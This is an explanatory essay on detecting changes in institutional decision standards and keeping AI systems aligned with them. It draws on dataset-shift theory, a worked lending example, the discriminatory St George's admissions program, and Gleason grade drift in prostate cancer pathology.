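# Aligning AI to institutional standards that change over time

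## How a record of past decisions can stop matching the standard

Institutions that decide many cases of the same kind, such as patent or medical school applications, use a standard to separate what they approve from what they reject. The standard is a rule or threshold, which may be written down or only practised. Most of these institutions also keep decision records, which store each case's known features and the decision reached. An AI system can learn from thousands of these records what the institution tends to approve, then advise the people who decide new cases or decide some of them itself.

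The system learns the standard used in the recorded decisions. Its operators may want it to apply a different one, the target standard, because standards can change. A legislature may amend a statute, or a panel may grow stricter without any of its members noticing. A system trained on the old records then keeps applying a standard that the institution has abandoned, while one retrained on new records may copy a change nobody meant to make. In either case, someone first has to find out whether the standard changed, but the figures that institutions usually watch, such as the share of applications they approve, can rise or fall for unrelated reasons.

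### Learning a standard from records

In machine learning papers, x stands for the features of a case and y for the decision. For a lender, x might include income, debts and years of employment, while y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. Training fits a function that estimates p(y|x), the probability of decision y given features x. If applications came in only two types, strong and weak, the lender could estimate this probability by counting. If it had approved 80 of its last 100 strong applications, the next strong one would get an approval probability of 80%. With dozens of features, hardly any two cases match exactly, so a regression or a neural network estimates the probability from similar cases instead. The operator then picks a cut-off, often 50%, above which the system recommends approval.

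That makes p(y|x) the closest thing to a standard in the records, provided y is the institution's judgement. Sometimes y is a fact that people use as a proxy for that judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a study of how labelling practices affect automated judgement, gives the example of courts that use a predicted likelihood of reoffending to decide bail and sentences. A model can predict reoffending well without containing any information about how much risk a court is willing to accept.

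A language model can also pick up a standard from past decisions without being trained on them, if an operator places similar cases next to the new one. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, gave models a written policy, a borderline refund or claim request, and three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing only the recorded decisions on the past cases from deny to approve raised approvals by about 30 to 55 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of policies. In one case, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its co-operative mode. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases were marked as denials, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approvals. The effect was only 9 points when the past cases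 were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, so most of it depends on a close match. Yao and colleagues did not study changes over time, but their results suggest that if a refund desk relaxed its practice last month and left the older denials in its database, the model would probably lean towards the old practice, mostly on requests where the written rules leave room for judgment.

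### Which quantity moves

A body of decision records has a joint distribution p(x, y), which factors in two equivalent ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

The case mix, p(x), is the kinds of cases that come up and their proportions. The base rate, p(y), is here the overall share of approvals. p(x|y) describes what approved and refused cases each typically look like, and p(y|x) describes how the institution treats a case of a given kind. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, classify the ways data can change by which of these four change and which stay fixed.

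Under covariate shift p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays fixed. Different cases come in, and the institution still decides like cases alike.

Under label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays fixed. The medical survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) limits the term to problems where y causes x, as a disease causes symptoms. In a pandemic, more people have the disease but it causes the same symptoms, so a patient with those symptoms is more likely to have it than before. This means p(y|x) also changes, even though nobody has redefined the disease.

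Under concept drift, p(y|x) changes because the meaning of y has changed, so the same case would now get a different decision. In pure concept drift, p(x) stays fixed. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of tax law, where an amendment changes which taxpayers count as compliant. González and colleagues describe a moved threshold in these terms. When the bar for a positive decision rises, some former positives become negatives, which changes p(y|x), p(x|y) and usually p(y), but not p(x).

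Like a growing number of papers, *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in p(x, y), including a change only in who applies. For questions about standards, only the narrower meaning, a change in p(y | x), is useful.

Label shift fits lending when the decision depends on a fact that the recorded features only partly reveal, even though the decision does not cause the application in the way a disease causes a cough. Suppose loan officers approve the applicants who can repay, which they find out in conversation, while the file records only whether the paperwork looks strong. If a smaller share of applicants can repay, strong paperwork becomes a weaker sign of ability to repay. Officers then turn down a larger share of the applicants with strong paperwork, even though their standard has not changed.

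### One falling approval rate, three explanations

A hypothetical lender illustrates why the difference matters. In year one, half of its applications are strong and half are weak. It approves 80% of the strong ones and 20% of the weak ones, which is 50% overall. In year two, it approves 38% overall. Each of the three shifts can produce exactly that figure.

| | Year one | Year two, covariate shift | Year two, label shift | Year two, concept drift |
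|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approval rate | 50% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Strong share of applications | 50% | 30% | 42.8% | 50% |
| Approval rate, strong | 80% | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Approval rate, weak | 20% | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| Strong share of approved cases | 80% | 63% | 80% | 89% |
| Strong share of refused cases | 20% | 10% | 20% | 26% |

If the cause is covariate shift, the year-one model is still right. Applying its rates to the new mix gives 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%. A cruder model that fits some kinds of case better than others may need refitting, with the old records reweighted to resemble the new applicants.

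If the cause is label shift, the operator can rescale the old probabilities by Bayes' theorem, as *Shift Happens* (2021) describes. In year one, the odds of approval for a strong case were 80 to 20, or 4. Approvals are now 0.76 times as common (38/50) and refusals 1.24 times as common (62/50), so the new odds are 4 × 0.76/1.24 = 2.45, a probability of 71%. The same calculation lowers the probability for weak cases from 20% to 13%. The operator needs the new overall approval rate, which statisticians can estimate from undecided cases if the new decisions are not yet in.

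If the cause is concept drift, the 68% and 8% figures can't be calculated from year-one data, because the lender could just as easily have cut approvals only for weak applicants, or only for strong ones. González and colleagues conclude that a model can handle this kind of change only through a later round of learning, possibly from new labelled examples.

Choosing the wrong correction introduces a new error. Suppose only the mix of applications changed, but an analyst who sees only the drop to 38% applies the Bayes rescaling. This counts the drop twice, so the model predicts about 31% approvals when the lender grants 38%. If the analyst instead leaves the model alone after real concept drift, it predicts too many approvals, 80 per 100 strong applications when the lender grants 68.

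Accuracy figures may not reveal the problem either. With a cut-off of 50%, the year-one model recommends approving every strong application and refusing every weak one. The lender's decisions agree with those recommendations 80% of the time in year one, and also in year two under all three explanations. The exact tie is a coincidence of the numbers, but it shows that overall accuracy can stay the same while the mix of errors changes. Under concept drift, out of 100 applications, the model recommends approving 16 strong ones that the lender refuses, up from 10, and refusing 4 weak ones that the lender approves, down from 10.

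A steady overall rate of outcomes doesn't show that the underlying data has stayed the same. In *Understanding Concept Drift*, Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017) measured drift in each distribution separately for data on whether electricity prices in south-east Australia had gone up or down relative to their recent average. When a trial market between the states opened on 2 May 1997, drift in the features jumped immediately, and three of the five features had been constant until that day. The share of ups and downs drifted relatively little throughout.

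A breakdown by type of case separates the explanations. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) turns this into a general method. In one of its examples, a model that predicts who has a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The paper compares the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people found in both, with the mix held equal, and attributes that difference to a change in p(y|x). It attributes the rest of the drop in accuracy to the mix of people. For the invented lender, the same method means comparing strong applications across the two years, then weak ones.

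### How fast the standard moves

Even when the standard has clearly changed, the operator has to decide which old records still apply, and that depends on how it changed. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) describes sudden drift, where one source of data replaces another at a point in time, and gradual drift, where both stay active for a while and the newer one appears more and more often. Incremental drift moves through many small steps, and in recurring drift an earlier pattern returns at no fixed date. A statute that takes effect on a set date produces sudden drift. An office whose reviewers adopt a stricter reading one after another produces gradual drift. A grant fund that tightens its criteria whenever money runs short, then relaxes them, produces recurring drift.

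After a sudden change, the usual remedy is a training window that excludes every record from before the change. In the table's concept drift example, an operator who instead pools the two years gets a model with approval rates of 74% and 14%, a standard the lender did not apply in either year. Gradual change is harder to catch because the first few strict decisions look like ordinary noise. Cutting by date also fails while both standards are in use, so Žliobaitė notes a preference for selecting individual records. The same preference applies to recurring change, where old records should be kept because the last tight period may be the best guide to the next one.

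### Features nobody recorded

The breakdown by type works only if "strong" means the same thing in both years. No application in the example was judged in both years, which is normal. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) identifies this lack of cases with labels from both periods as the central difficulty. The comparison is therefore between different cases that look alike on whichever features someone recorded.

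Suppose the lender also considers whether an applicant has a guarantor, but the database has no field for it. The lender approves every strong applicant with a guarantor and 60% of those without. It approves 40% of weak applicants with a guarantor and none of those without. In year one, half of each group has a guarantor, which gives the same approval rates as before, 80% for strong applicants and 20% for weak ones. In year two, only a fifth of each group has one. The approval rate for strong applicants falls to 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60% = 68%, and the rate for weak applicants falls to 0.2 × 40% = 8%. These are the concept-drift figures in the table, even though the lender has not changed its standard.

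*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that the problem is general. Two periods related by covariate shift on the full set of features can lose that relation when some features are dropped, and p(y|x) then appears to have changed. Roughly, the relation is guaranteed to hold only if the remaining features contain all the information the full set has for predicting y. Label shift still holds when features are dropped. This matters for institutions because people who decide cases nearly always know things that the file omits. A fall in approvals within every recorded category is therefore evidence of a stricter standard, but weaker evidence than it looks. When p(y|x) appears to have changed, Cai and colleagues suggest looking for additional features that make the relationship stable again. A more direct check is to have people who apply the new standard re-judge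 the old cases, using everything the first reviewers saw.

### Outcomes seen for only some cases

A lender's records contain a decision for every application, but they show repayment only for the loans it granted. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the name "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for cases decided one way. Selective labels matter more for judging whether an institution decides well than for learning how it decides, and anyone who wants to know whether a new standard is an improvement faces the problem from the start.

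In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem as a student consultant to a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had approved, he could check whether the borrower had repaid. He had no way to check the model when it would have approved someone the officers had refused, because no loan had been made. All of those applicants might have repaid, or none of them, so such cases can only widen the range of possible answers.

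In the invented example, that range grows when the standard tightens. The year-one model would approve all strong applications, but the lender refuses 10 of these per 100 applications in year one and 16 after the concept drift. The model's decision therefore differs from the lender's in more cases, and none of those cases has an outcome. There is also less evidence about weak borrowers, because the lender grants them 10 loans per 100 applications in year one and 4 in year two. If the tightening was a mistake, that would be hard to detect from the records made after it.

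Retraining on approved cases alone can make a model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small artificial example in which every observed outcome is a success, and training on those successes drives the model to the most extreme setting allowed. Unrecorded features add to the problem. In *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) point out that patients whom doctors chose to test may differ from untested ones in ways the doctor saw but didn't record, such as how much pain they were in. Their remedy is to add knowledge from outside the records. In a study of 54,746 younger British women, about half of whom had a mammogram in the ten years studied, they used published statistics to fix the overall rate of breast cancer at 2%, which limited what could be true of the untested half. Institutional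 standards rarely come with such a figure; nobody publishes the true share of loan applications that deserve approval, for example.

### Follow, hold or ask

Once the operator of a system has ruled out the mix, the base rate and the gaps in the file as explanations, what remains is a real change of standard. The operator can follow the change by retraining the model on year-two records until it reproduces the year-two rates of 68% and 8%. That is right if the lender meant to tighten its standard, but wrong if the cause was, say, a backlog that left reviewers too little time to read the weaker files properly. The operator can instead keep recommending at the year-one rates, which protects applicants if the change was accidental but defies the institution if it was deliberate. The operator can't tell from x and y which of these happened, because a policy and a lapse can leave identical records.

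The remaining response is to refer the question back to the institution. Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma (2023), in *An End-to-End Approach for Online Decision Mining and Decision Drift Analysis*, designed software along these lines for business processes. In their example, a lender makes an extensive check on loans above 80,000, and a new regulation lowers the limit to 50,000. The software learns the rule from incoming cases and monitors signs that it has changed, such as the share of applications that get the extensive check. A rise from 30% to 40% might result from a new limit or from customers asking for larger loans, so the software also tracks the amounts requested and the accuracy of the learned rule. When it detects a drift, it notifies the users, who can check whether the change was intentional.

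The system also relearns the rule immediately, so the new standard applies while users investigate the change. An operator could just as well keep the old rule until they answer. The choice hardly matters if they reply within a few hours, but if a committee takes six months, the operator will have applied the interim rule to six months of cases.

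## St George's medical school: a program that copied its selection panel

In the invented example, the lender's old records went out of date because the lender changed its standard. At St George's Hospital Medical School in London, the selectors kept their standard after Parliament banned race and sex discrimination in university admissions, and went on marking down women and applicants with foreign-sounding names. A member of staff then wrote a computer program that copied the selectors' decisions, and the school took the close match as proof that the program worked.

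### Fitting the program to the panel

Around 2,000 people a year (2,500 according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*) applied to St George's for 150 places. Staff rejected about three quarters of them on the application form alone, and about 70% of those who reached an interview got an offer, so the first reading of the forms decided most applicants' chances. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the readers. According to IEEE Spectrum, he wanted to automate the reading mainly to save time. He also hoped to make selection fairer, because a program would apply the same rules to every form, which his colleagues did not always do.

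Franglen studied how he and the other assessors chose applicants, wrote rules to imitate their choices, and kept revising the rules. *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that by 1979 the program's results correlated 90–95% with the panel's gradings. That year both the program and the human assessors screened the school's applicants. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. Franglen seems to have fitted the rules by hand, but with the same goal as training a model on decision records today.

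Applicants used a national form that had no question about race, so the program inferred race from surname and place of birth and classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, it could take 15 points off an applicant's score for a non-European name, and it took off 3 points on average for being a woman, whatever the applicant's academic record. When an internal review found that names and birthplaces affected the score, Franglen assured the committee that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference.

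### How it came out

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, had worked on discrimination in medicine for years. At interviews he kept seeing a handwritten number on each applicant's form, and he wrote to the dean four times to ask how the school selected its students. Collier recalled in a blog post more than thirty years later that he got one reply, which didn't address his concerns. The dean also told him in a corridor that he would not understand the computer program. Collier did not know that William Evans, a junior administrator, had complained internally in 1984 that the program discriminated. Evans's line manager had told him to keep the matter confidential so that Collier would not hear of it.

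In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an open office where Evans was entering applications. He saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19. He then asked him to enter the same applicant as female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. High scores counted against applicants, so the school would have interviewed the first version and rejected the second. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties IEEE Spectrum reports, although the magazine describes them as points taken off.

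Franglen came into the room during this conversation. When Collier told him the program was illegal, he answered, "It used to be worse". The next day Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the race discrimination law.

The commission's 1988 report found that the school had discriminated. Accounts of the scale differ. Lowry and Macpherson, writing within weeks of the report, say that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants each year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) gives up to 60 non-Caucasian candidates in one year. The commission may have examined a single year that others then took as typical, but this is a guess. Both accounts give 60 as an upper limit, about 3% of a year's applicants. Multiplying it by the four years in which the program did the screening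 would assume that every year was alike.

The school scrapped the program, tried to trace people it might have harmed, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. The commission could have served a formal notice against the school but decided not to. It criticised the many staff who did not know what the program contained, and the few who knew but did not report it. It recommended that no one person be solely responsible for any stage of selection.

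### The standard practised and the standard that binds

St George's selectors practised one standard, in which a foreign name counted against an applicant, while the law bound the school to another. The Sex Discrimination Act 1975 made it unlawful for a university's governing body to discriminate against a woman by refusing her application. The Race Relations Act 1976 did the same for race and came into force on 13 June 1977, as Gender Equalities at 50's *1976 Race Relations Act* records. The weaker Race Relations Act 1968 had already covered discrimination in "facilities for education, instruction or training", so on race the panel's practice may have been a decade behind the law by the time Franglen finished his program.

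The records contained only the first of these standards. In the notation used earlier, x includes the applicant's name and sex, y is the panel's grading, and p(y|x) stayed roughly the same while the law changed. A drift detector, which is software that raises an alarm when decisions on similar cases start to change, would have raised no alarm because the data showed no such change. Franglen's remark that things used to be worse could mean that the penalties had once been larger. In that case a detector might have picked up the improvement, but it would not have flagged the penalties that remained.

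Discarding the older records, the usual remedy after a sudden change, would not have helped either. The panel made the gradings used in the 1979 comparison about two years after the Race Relations Act took effect, and the program still matched them. A new law produces a sharp change in the records only if the people who decide cases start to follow it.

The program's 90–95% match with the selection panel persuaded the school's administrators that a program could replace the selectors. The figure measured how closely the program followed the standard the panel applied in practice. Nobody had compared the program with the standard the law required, and matching the panel more closely could easily move it further from that standard.

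As a rough example, suppose the panel interviews 500 of 2,000 applicants and the program agrees with the panel on 92% of them. This is only an illustration, because the editorial gives the real figure as a correlation and IEEE Spectrum gives it as a rate of agreement. A program that rejected everyone would already agree with the panel 75% of the time. Suppose removing the penalties for race and sex gives interviews to 60 people the program had rejected. If the number of interviews stays at 500, another 60 people lose theirs, so 120 decisions change, or 6% of the total. If the panel had applied the same penalties, most of those changes would count as errors. Agreement could fall as low as 86%, and anyone choosing between the two programs by their agreement with the panel would keep the unlawful one.

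The program could have penalised foreign names somewhat more heavily than the panel did and still agreed with it on more than 90% of applicants. Disagreement on 5–10% would be 100 to 200 people a year, more than the 60 who may have lost interviews. In their editorial, Lowry and Macpherson conclude from the high correlation that the program only reflected bias already in the system. They are probably mostly right, since Franglen built the rules from the panel's behaviour, but the correlation doesn't prove it. To find out, the school would have had to compare the program's errors for each group separately.

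After the program took over the screening in 1982, even that comparison became harder. The panel no longer graded the forms, so each new year of records contained the program's own choices. A successor trained on those records could have matched them perfectly and applied the same penalties.

### A diverse intake

The makeup of the student body gave little sign of the problem with the program. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, and that St George's admitted more students from ethnic minorities than most other London schools. They found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it made them wonder what the other schools were doing.

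A school could discriminate and still look good on this measure for several reasons, one of which is timing. Burke and Collier counted names among students who took their final examinations between 1982 and 1984. Medical degrees take about five years, so nearly all of these students must have entered before the program did all the screening. The 12% is therefore evidence about the human panel, but hardly any evidence about the program.

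Another is that some students came in by a different route. Younge reports that 37% of non-Caucasian entrants to St George's came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasian entrants. Clearing is the process by which applicants without a place fill vacancies once exam results are out, and these applicants had the grades. If those rates applied to an intake that was 12% non-Caucasian, non-Caucasians would make up about 31% of the students who entered through clearing and only 9% of those who entered by the ordinary route. A school that watched only the overall share would have missed that difference and had no reason to examine its screening.

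The intake also means little unless it is compared with the applicants, as the editorial points out. Nobody could make that comparison in the 1980s because the application form did not ask about race. The commission recommended adding the question, and national monitoring began in 1990. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995) found that 26.3% of applicants to all 28 British medical schools in 1990 came from ethnic minorities. By comparison, 12% does not look high, although the two figures come from different years and the 12% is based on names, while the 26.3% is based on ethnic origin.

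### Changing only the name or the sex

Collier's test at Evans's desk showed in a minute or so that changing an applicant's race and sex changed the program's score, which the correlation and the intake figures had not shown. He kept the rest of the application the same, so nothing else could explain the difference. Unrecorded features could not have affected the score, because the program could use only what Evans typed in.

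One pair of scores is still a small test. Collier changed race and sex together, so we can't tell from his numbers alone how much of the 18 points came from race, though Evans told him that race counted for much more than sex. Scoring the other two combinations would have separated the two effects. Scoring a whole year's applications in each version would also have shown how many applicants moved between interview and rejection, which matters more to them than the size of the penalty. The school could have done all of this in 1979, when it was already running every application through the program.

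The statistician Thomas Lumley (2018) made a similar point when he compared St George's with a hiring tool at Amazon. He argued that however the bias got into the system, the people responsible should have known it was possible and audited the results.

Such an audit needs a list of the features that must not count, which the decision records can't supply. At St George's that list came from the two Acts. The tester also has to change everything that reveals the feature. Swapping the surname but leaving a foreign birthplace might not have changed the program's classification, and a system that reads whole application letters could infer an applicant's sex from a reference that calls her "she". Swapping names will not expose a rule that penalises something correlated with race, such as having attended certain schools.

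Researchers can run the same test on people, but they have to deceive employers to do it, which testing a program does not require. Aneez Esmail and Sam Everington applied for 23 junior hospital posts with 46 made-up CVs, half with English names and half with Asian ones. The applicants had the same experience and training, but those with English names were twice as likely to be shortlisted, as The BMJ later recounted. When the two doctors repeated the exercise for 50 posts, in *Asian doctors are still being discriminated against* (1997), employers shortlisted 52% of the English-named applicants and 36% of the Asian-named ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.4% to 25%, so the second result on its own does not quite rule out chance. In *The perils of researching racial discrimination* (2020), Esmail and Everington recall that the first study led to fraud charges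 against them, which prosecutors did not pursue, and to threats of misconduct proceedings from the General Medical Council, the doctors' regulator.

Where swapping is impractical, the records can support a weaker version of the check if they include the right details. McManus and colleagues compared applicants after allowing for educational and some other differences, and found that those from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to gain a place. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to the name on the form. The disadvantage had shrunk since 1986. The researchers recommended anonymous application forms, which would have hidden from selectors one of the two details that Franglen's program used to infer race.

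## Prostate cancer grading: the same slides graded twice

Hospitals often keep the glass slides from a cancer biopsy for years, so a pathologist today can grade the same tissue that a colleague graded in 1990. Few institutions can repeat an old decision so closely. St George's could not interview its 1979 applicants again, and the invented lender saw each application in only one year. When the same slide gets two different grades, the difference has to come from the grader, the standard the grader applied, or the condition of the slide, rather than from a change in the mix of cases.

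### The Gleason score and its revisions

The grading system goes back to Donald Gleason, the pathologist for a group of American treatment trials in the 1960s. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes how he sorted tumours by the way they grow, from pattern 1, with well-formed and tightly packed glands, to pattern 5, with hardly any glands left. The Gleason score adds the most common pattern in a tumour to the second most common, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 scores 3+4=7. Doctors rely on the score when deciding whether to treat a man immediately or monitor him.

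The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) revised the grading rules at meetings in 2005, 2014 and 2019. In 2005 it advised pathologists to give a needle biopsy a score below 5 "rarely, if ever", and told them to count most cribriform growth (sheets of tumour cells with holes in them) as pattern 4. In 2014 it moved glomeruloid glands and the remaining small cribriform glands into pattern 4. It also adopted five grade groups: scores up to 6 are group 1, 3+4 is group 2, 4+3 is group 3, 8 is group 4, and 9 and 10 are group 5.

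The 2019 meeting dealt partly with how to score a pattern that makes up only a small part of a tumour. Under its rules, a tumour with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5 scores 3+5=8 on a biopsy but 3+4=7 on a surgically removed prostate. The 2005 and 2014 changes matter more for old records. Both moved borderline tissue from pattern 3 to pattern 4, so the same tumour's score could rise from 6 to 7.

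### Old slides, new grades

Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues studied 1,858 Connecticut men diagnosed with prostate cancer from 1990 to 1992 (*Prostate cancer and the Will Rogers phenomenon*, 2005). An experienced pathologist re-read their biopsy slides in 2002–2004. The new score was higher for 55% of the samples, lower for 14% and the same for 31%, according to *Are historical studies relevant in the setting of grade migration?*, an editorial in the urology journal BJU International. The mean score rose from 5.95 to 6.8.

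Albertsen and colleagues then calculated the men's death rate from prostate cancer twice, once using the original Gleason scores and once using the new ones. They adjusted both rates to the same mix of scores, as a researcher would when comparing patients from two periods. The rate fell from 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the original scores to 1.50 with the new ones, an apparent improvement of 28%, even though both calculations counted the same deaths.

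The re-reading ended before ISUP changed the rules in 2005, so either this pathologist graded unusually high or practice had changed before the written standard did. Swedish records suggest that practice had already changed somewhat. Danneman, Drevin and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of prostate biopsies for predicting Gleason score in radical prostatectomy specimens*, found that the biopsy score matched the score of the removed prostate in 55% of men in 2000 and 68% in 2012, and nine of those 13 points came before 2005. An operator who discarded every record from before the 2005 meeting would therefore be using a cutoff that falls after practice had begun to change.

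Swanson, Trevathan and colleagues (2020) regraded whole prostates removed from 499 patients between 1985 and 1995, and had 16.7 years of follow-up. After regrading, the share of patients with scores of 6 or less fell from 73% to 29%, and the death rate from prostate cancer was lower in every score group.

| Gleason score | Patients per 100, original | Patients per 100, regraded | Death rate, original | Death rate, regraded | Deaths per 100 patients, original | Deaths per 100 patients, regraded |
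|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | 73 | 29 | 5% | 3% | 3.65 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 25 | 63 | 10% | 6% | 2.50 | 3.78 |
| 8–9 | 2 | 8 | 29% | 26% | 0.58 | 2.08 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6.73 | 6.73 |

The last two columns show the number of patients multiplied by the death rate. Swanson and colleagues give the original share of scores 8–9 as 5%, but that would bring the total to 103%. The table uses 2% instead, which makes the two overall death rates equal, as they must be when no patient's outcome has changed.

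### The Will Rogers phenomenon

Doctors name this effect after a joke attributed to the American comedian Will Rogers, that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

Suppose that no patient in the table moved down a group. Then 44 of every 100 patients moved from the bottom group to a score of 7, and they accounted for 2.78 deaths, a death rate of 6.3%. That is worse than the 5% average of the group they left but better than the 10% average of the group they joined, so both averages improved. Another 6 patients moved from 7 to the top group with a death rate of 25%, which is also between the averages of the group they left (10%) and the group they joined (29%). Both averages improve whenever the cases that move lie between them in this way, as borderline cases usually do.

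A hospital that compared its score-7 patients across the two gradings would see deaths fall from 10% to 6% and might credit better surgery. Cazzaniga and colleagues (2019), discussed in the BJU International editorial, encountered this problem when they compared Swedish men diagnosed in 2005–2006 with men from a Scandinavian trial of the 1990s. At the same grade, all-cause mortality was about a third lower in the later patients. Mortality was similar when the trial's patients were compared with later patients one grade group higher.

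When grading standards change, a prediction model that takes the Gleason score as an input becomes inaccurate. If a 7 carried a 10% risk of death in the original grades it was trained on, the model will overestimate the risk for a patient who gets a 7 today. Treatment rules can also go wrong. A clinic that operated on everyone with a score of 7 or more would go from treating 27 of every 100 of these patients to treating 71. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders note that some monitoring programmes have since adjusted by accepting men with a 3+4 score if only a small percentage of the tumour is pattern 4.

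### Gleason drift in different patients

Most institutions lack the resources to re-read their archives, so researchers often look for Gleason drift, the gradual rise in scores for similar tumours, by comparing different patients over time. Oxley, Simpkin and colleagues (2015), in *Gleason drift in the NIHR Protect study*, analysed 3,282 biopsies containing cancer from ProtecT, a British trial that recruited men between 1999 and 2010. The odds of a higher score category rose by 4.9% a year. Over eleven years that compounds to about 1.7 times the original odds, so if 30% of the cancers had scored above 6 at the start, about 42% would have by the end. Scores shifted from 3+3 to 3+4, with no significant change in the share scoring 4+3 or higher. A looser definition of pattern 4 should first appear as a shift from 3+3 to 3+4, but the men were different each year, so their tumours may have differed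 too.

*Gleason inflation 1998–2011* (Danneman, Drevin and colleagues, 2015) compared men with similar disease, using the records of 97,168 Swedish men. Screening was finding cancers earlier, which should have lowered Gleason scores. Yet among men with early-stage tumours and low levels of PSA, a blood marker for the disease, the share scoring 7 or more rose from 16% to 40%. Among men with advanced tumours and high PSA, it rose from 65% to 94%.

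Berg, Thomsen and colleagues, in *The impact of the 2005 International Society of Urological Pathology consensus guidelines on Gleason grading*, paired 215 Danish men who had surgery before the revision with 215 who had it afterwards, matching them on biopsy score, stage, PSA and whether the surgeon had removed the whole tumour. Within five years, PSA, the cancer marker, had returned in 34.0% of the earlier group and 13.9% of the later one. According to a commentary on the study, doctors had typically taken six tissue cores per biopsy in the earlier period and ten in the later one. With fewer cores, a biopsy is more likely to miss the worst part of a tumour, so some men in the earlier group with a biopsy score of 6 had high-grade cancer that no pathologist could have seen in the samples. So even with close matching, some of the apparent change in grading was a change in sampling. Re-reading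 a slide avoids this problem because the tissue is the same both times.

### Re-judging as a method

Any institution that keeps its old files can copy the procedure by drawing a random sample of old cases, hiding the original decisions and outcomes, and asking people who apply the current standard to decide the cases again. It can then tabulate the old decisions against the new ones.

Assuming nobody moved down, Swanson and colleagues' figures give such a table. Of the patients with an original score of 6 or less, 40% stay there and 60% move to 7. Of the original 7s, 76% stay and 24% move to 8–9. A researcher could then translate an archive of 1,000 old 6s and 500 old 7s into about 400 cases at 6 or less, 980 at 7 and 120 at 8–9. This works only if the archive resembles the sample. In *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients*, a single pathologist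 applying the 2014 rules moved only 36% of a low-risk group up from 6.

*Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2025) describes a large regrading exercise in Sweden. Pathologists regraded biopsies from 1998–2015 by the 2014 rules, without seeing the original grades or knowing which men had died. One pathologist graded nearly all the tissue, so that a change of grader would not be mistaken for a change over time.

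Mixing recent cases into the pile also helps. It keeps reviewers from treating old cases differently, and it shows how much a reviewer's grading differs from that of current colleagues. If a reviewer raises the grade on 10% of the slides that colleagues graded last month, raising it on a similar share of slides from 1995 is no evidence that the standard has changed.

The number of cases needed depends on how many change sides. Take a cut-off such as a score of 7. Let u be the share of cases that cross it upwards on re-judging, d the share that cross it downwards, and n the number of cases. The estimated change in the share above the cut-off is u − d, and its standard error is

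√[(u + d − (u − d)²) / n]

Suppose reviewers re-judge 400 old cases, and 7% move above the cut-off while 2% move below it. The estimated rise in the share above the cut-off is 5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.5, which gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 8 points. If the institution instead compares 400 old decisions with 400 recent ones on different cases, and the share above the cut-off rises from 30% to 35%, the standard error is 3.3 points. The 95% interval is then about −1.5 to 11.5 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Matching the precision of re-judging would take about 2,000 cases from each period, and a change in the case mix could still explain the result.

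### What a second reading can't settle

The formula covers only chance differences in which cases are sampled, not differences between reviewers, and pathologists differ a lot. Researchers measure their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues (2025), in *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, cite values from 0.30 to 0.70 between pathologists. If reviewers typically differed by 8 points (an invented figure) in the share of slides they graded above the cut-off, using a single reviewer would add 8 points of uncertainty whether that person read 400 slides or 40,000. Averaging four independent reviewers would reduce this to 4 points.

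Reviewers also know things that the original graders didn't. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders suggest that some tumours given the lowest scores in the 1960s to 1980s were really adenosis, a harmless growth that pathologists now distinguish from cancer with a special stain. A new diagnosis for such a slide reflects better knowledge as well as a different threshold. In other ways reviewers may know less, because they can't order another stain or a fresh cut of tissue during a retrospective study.

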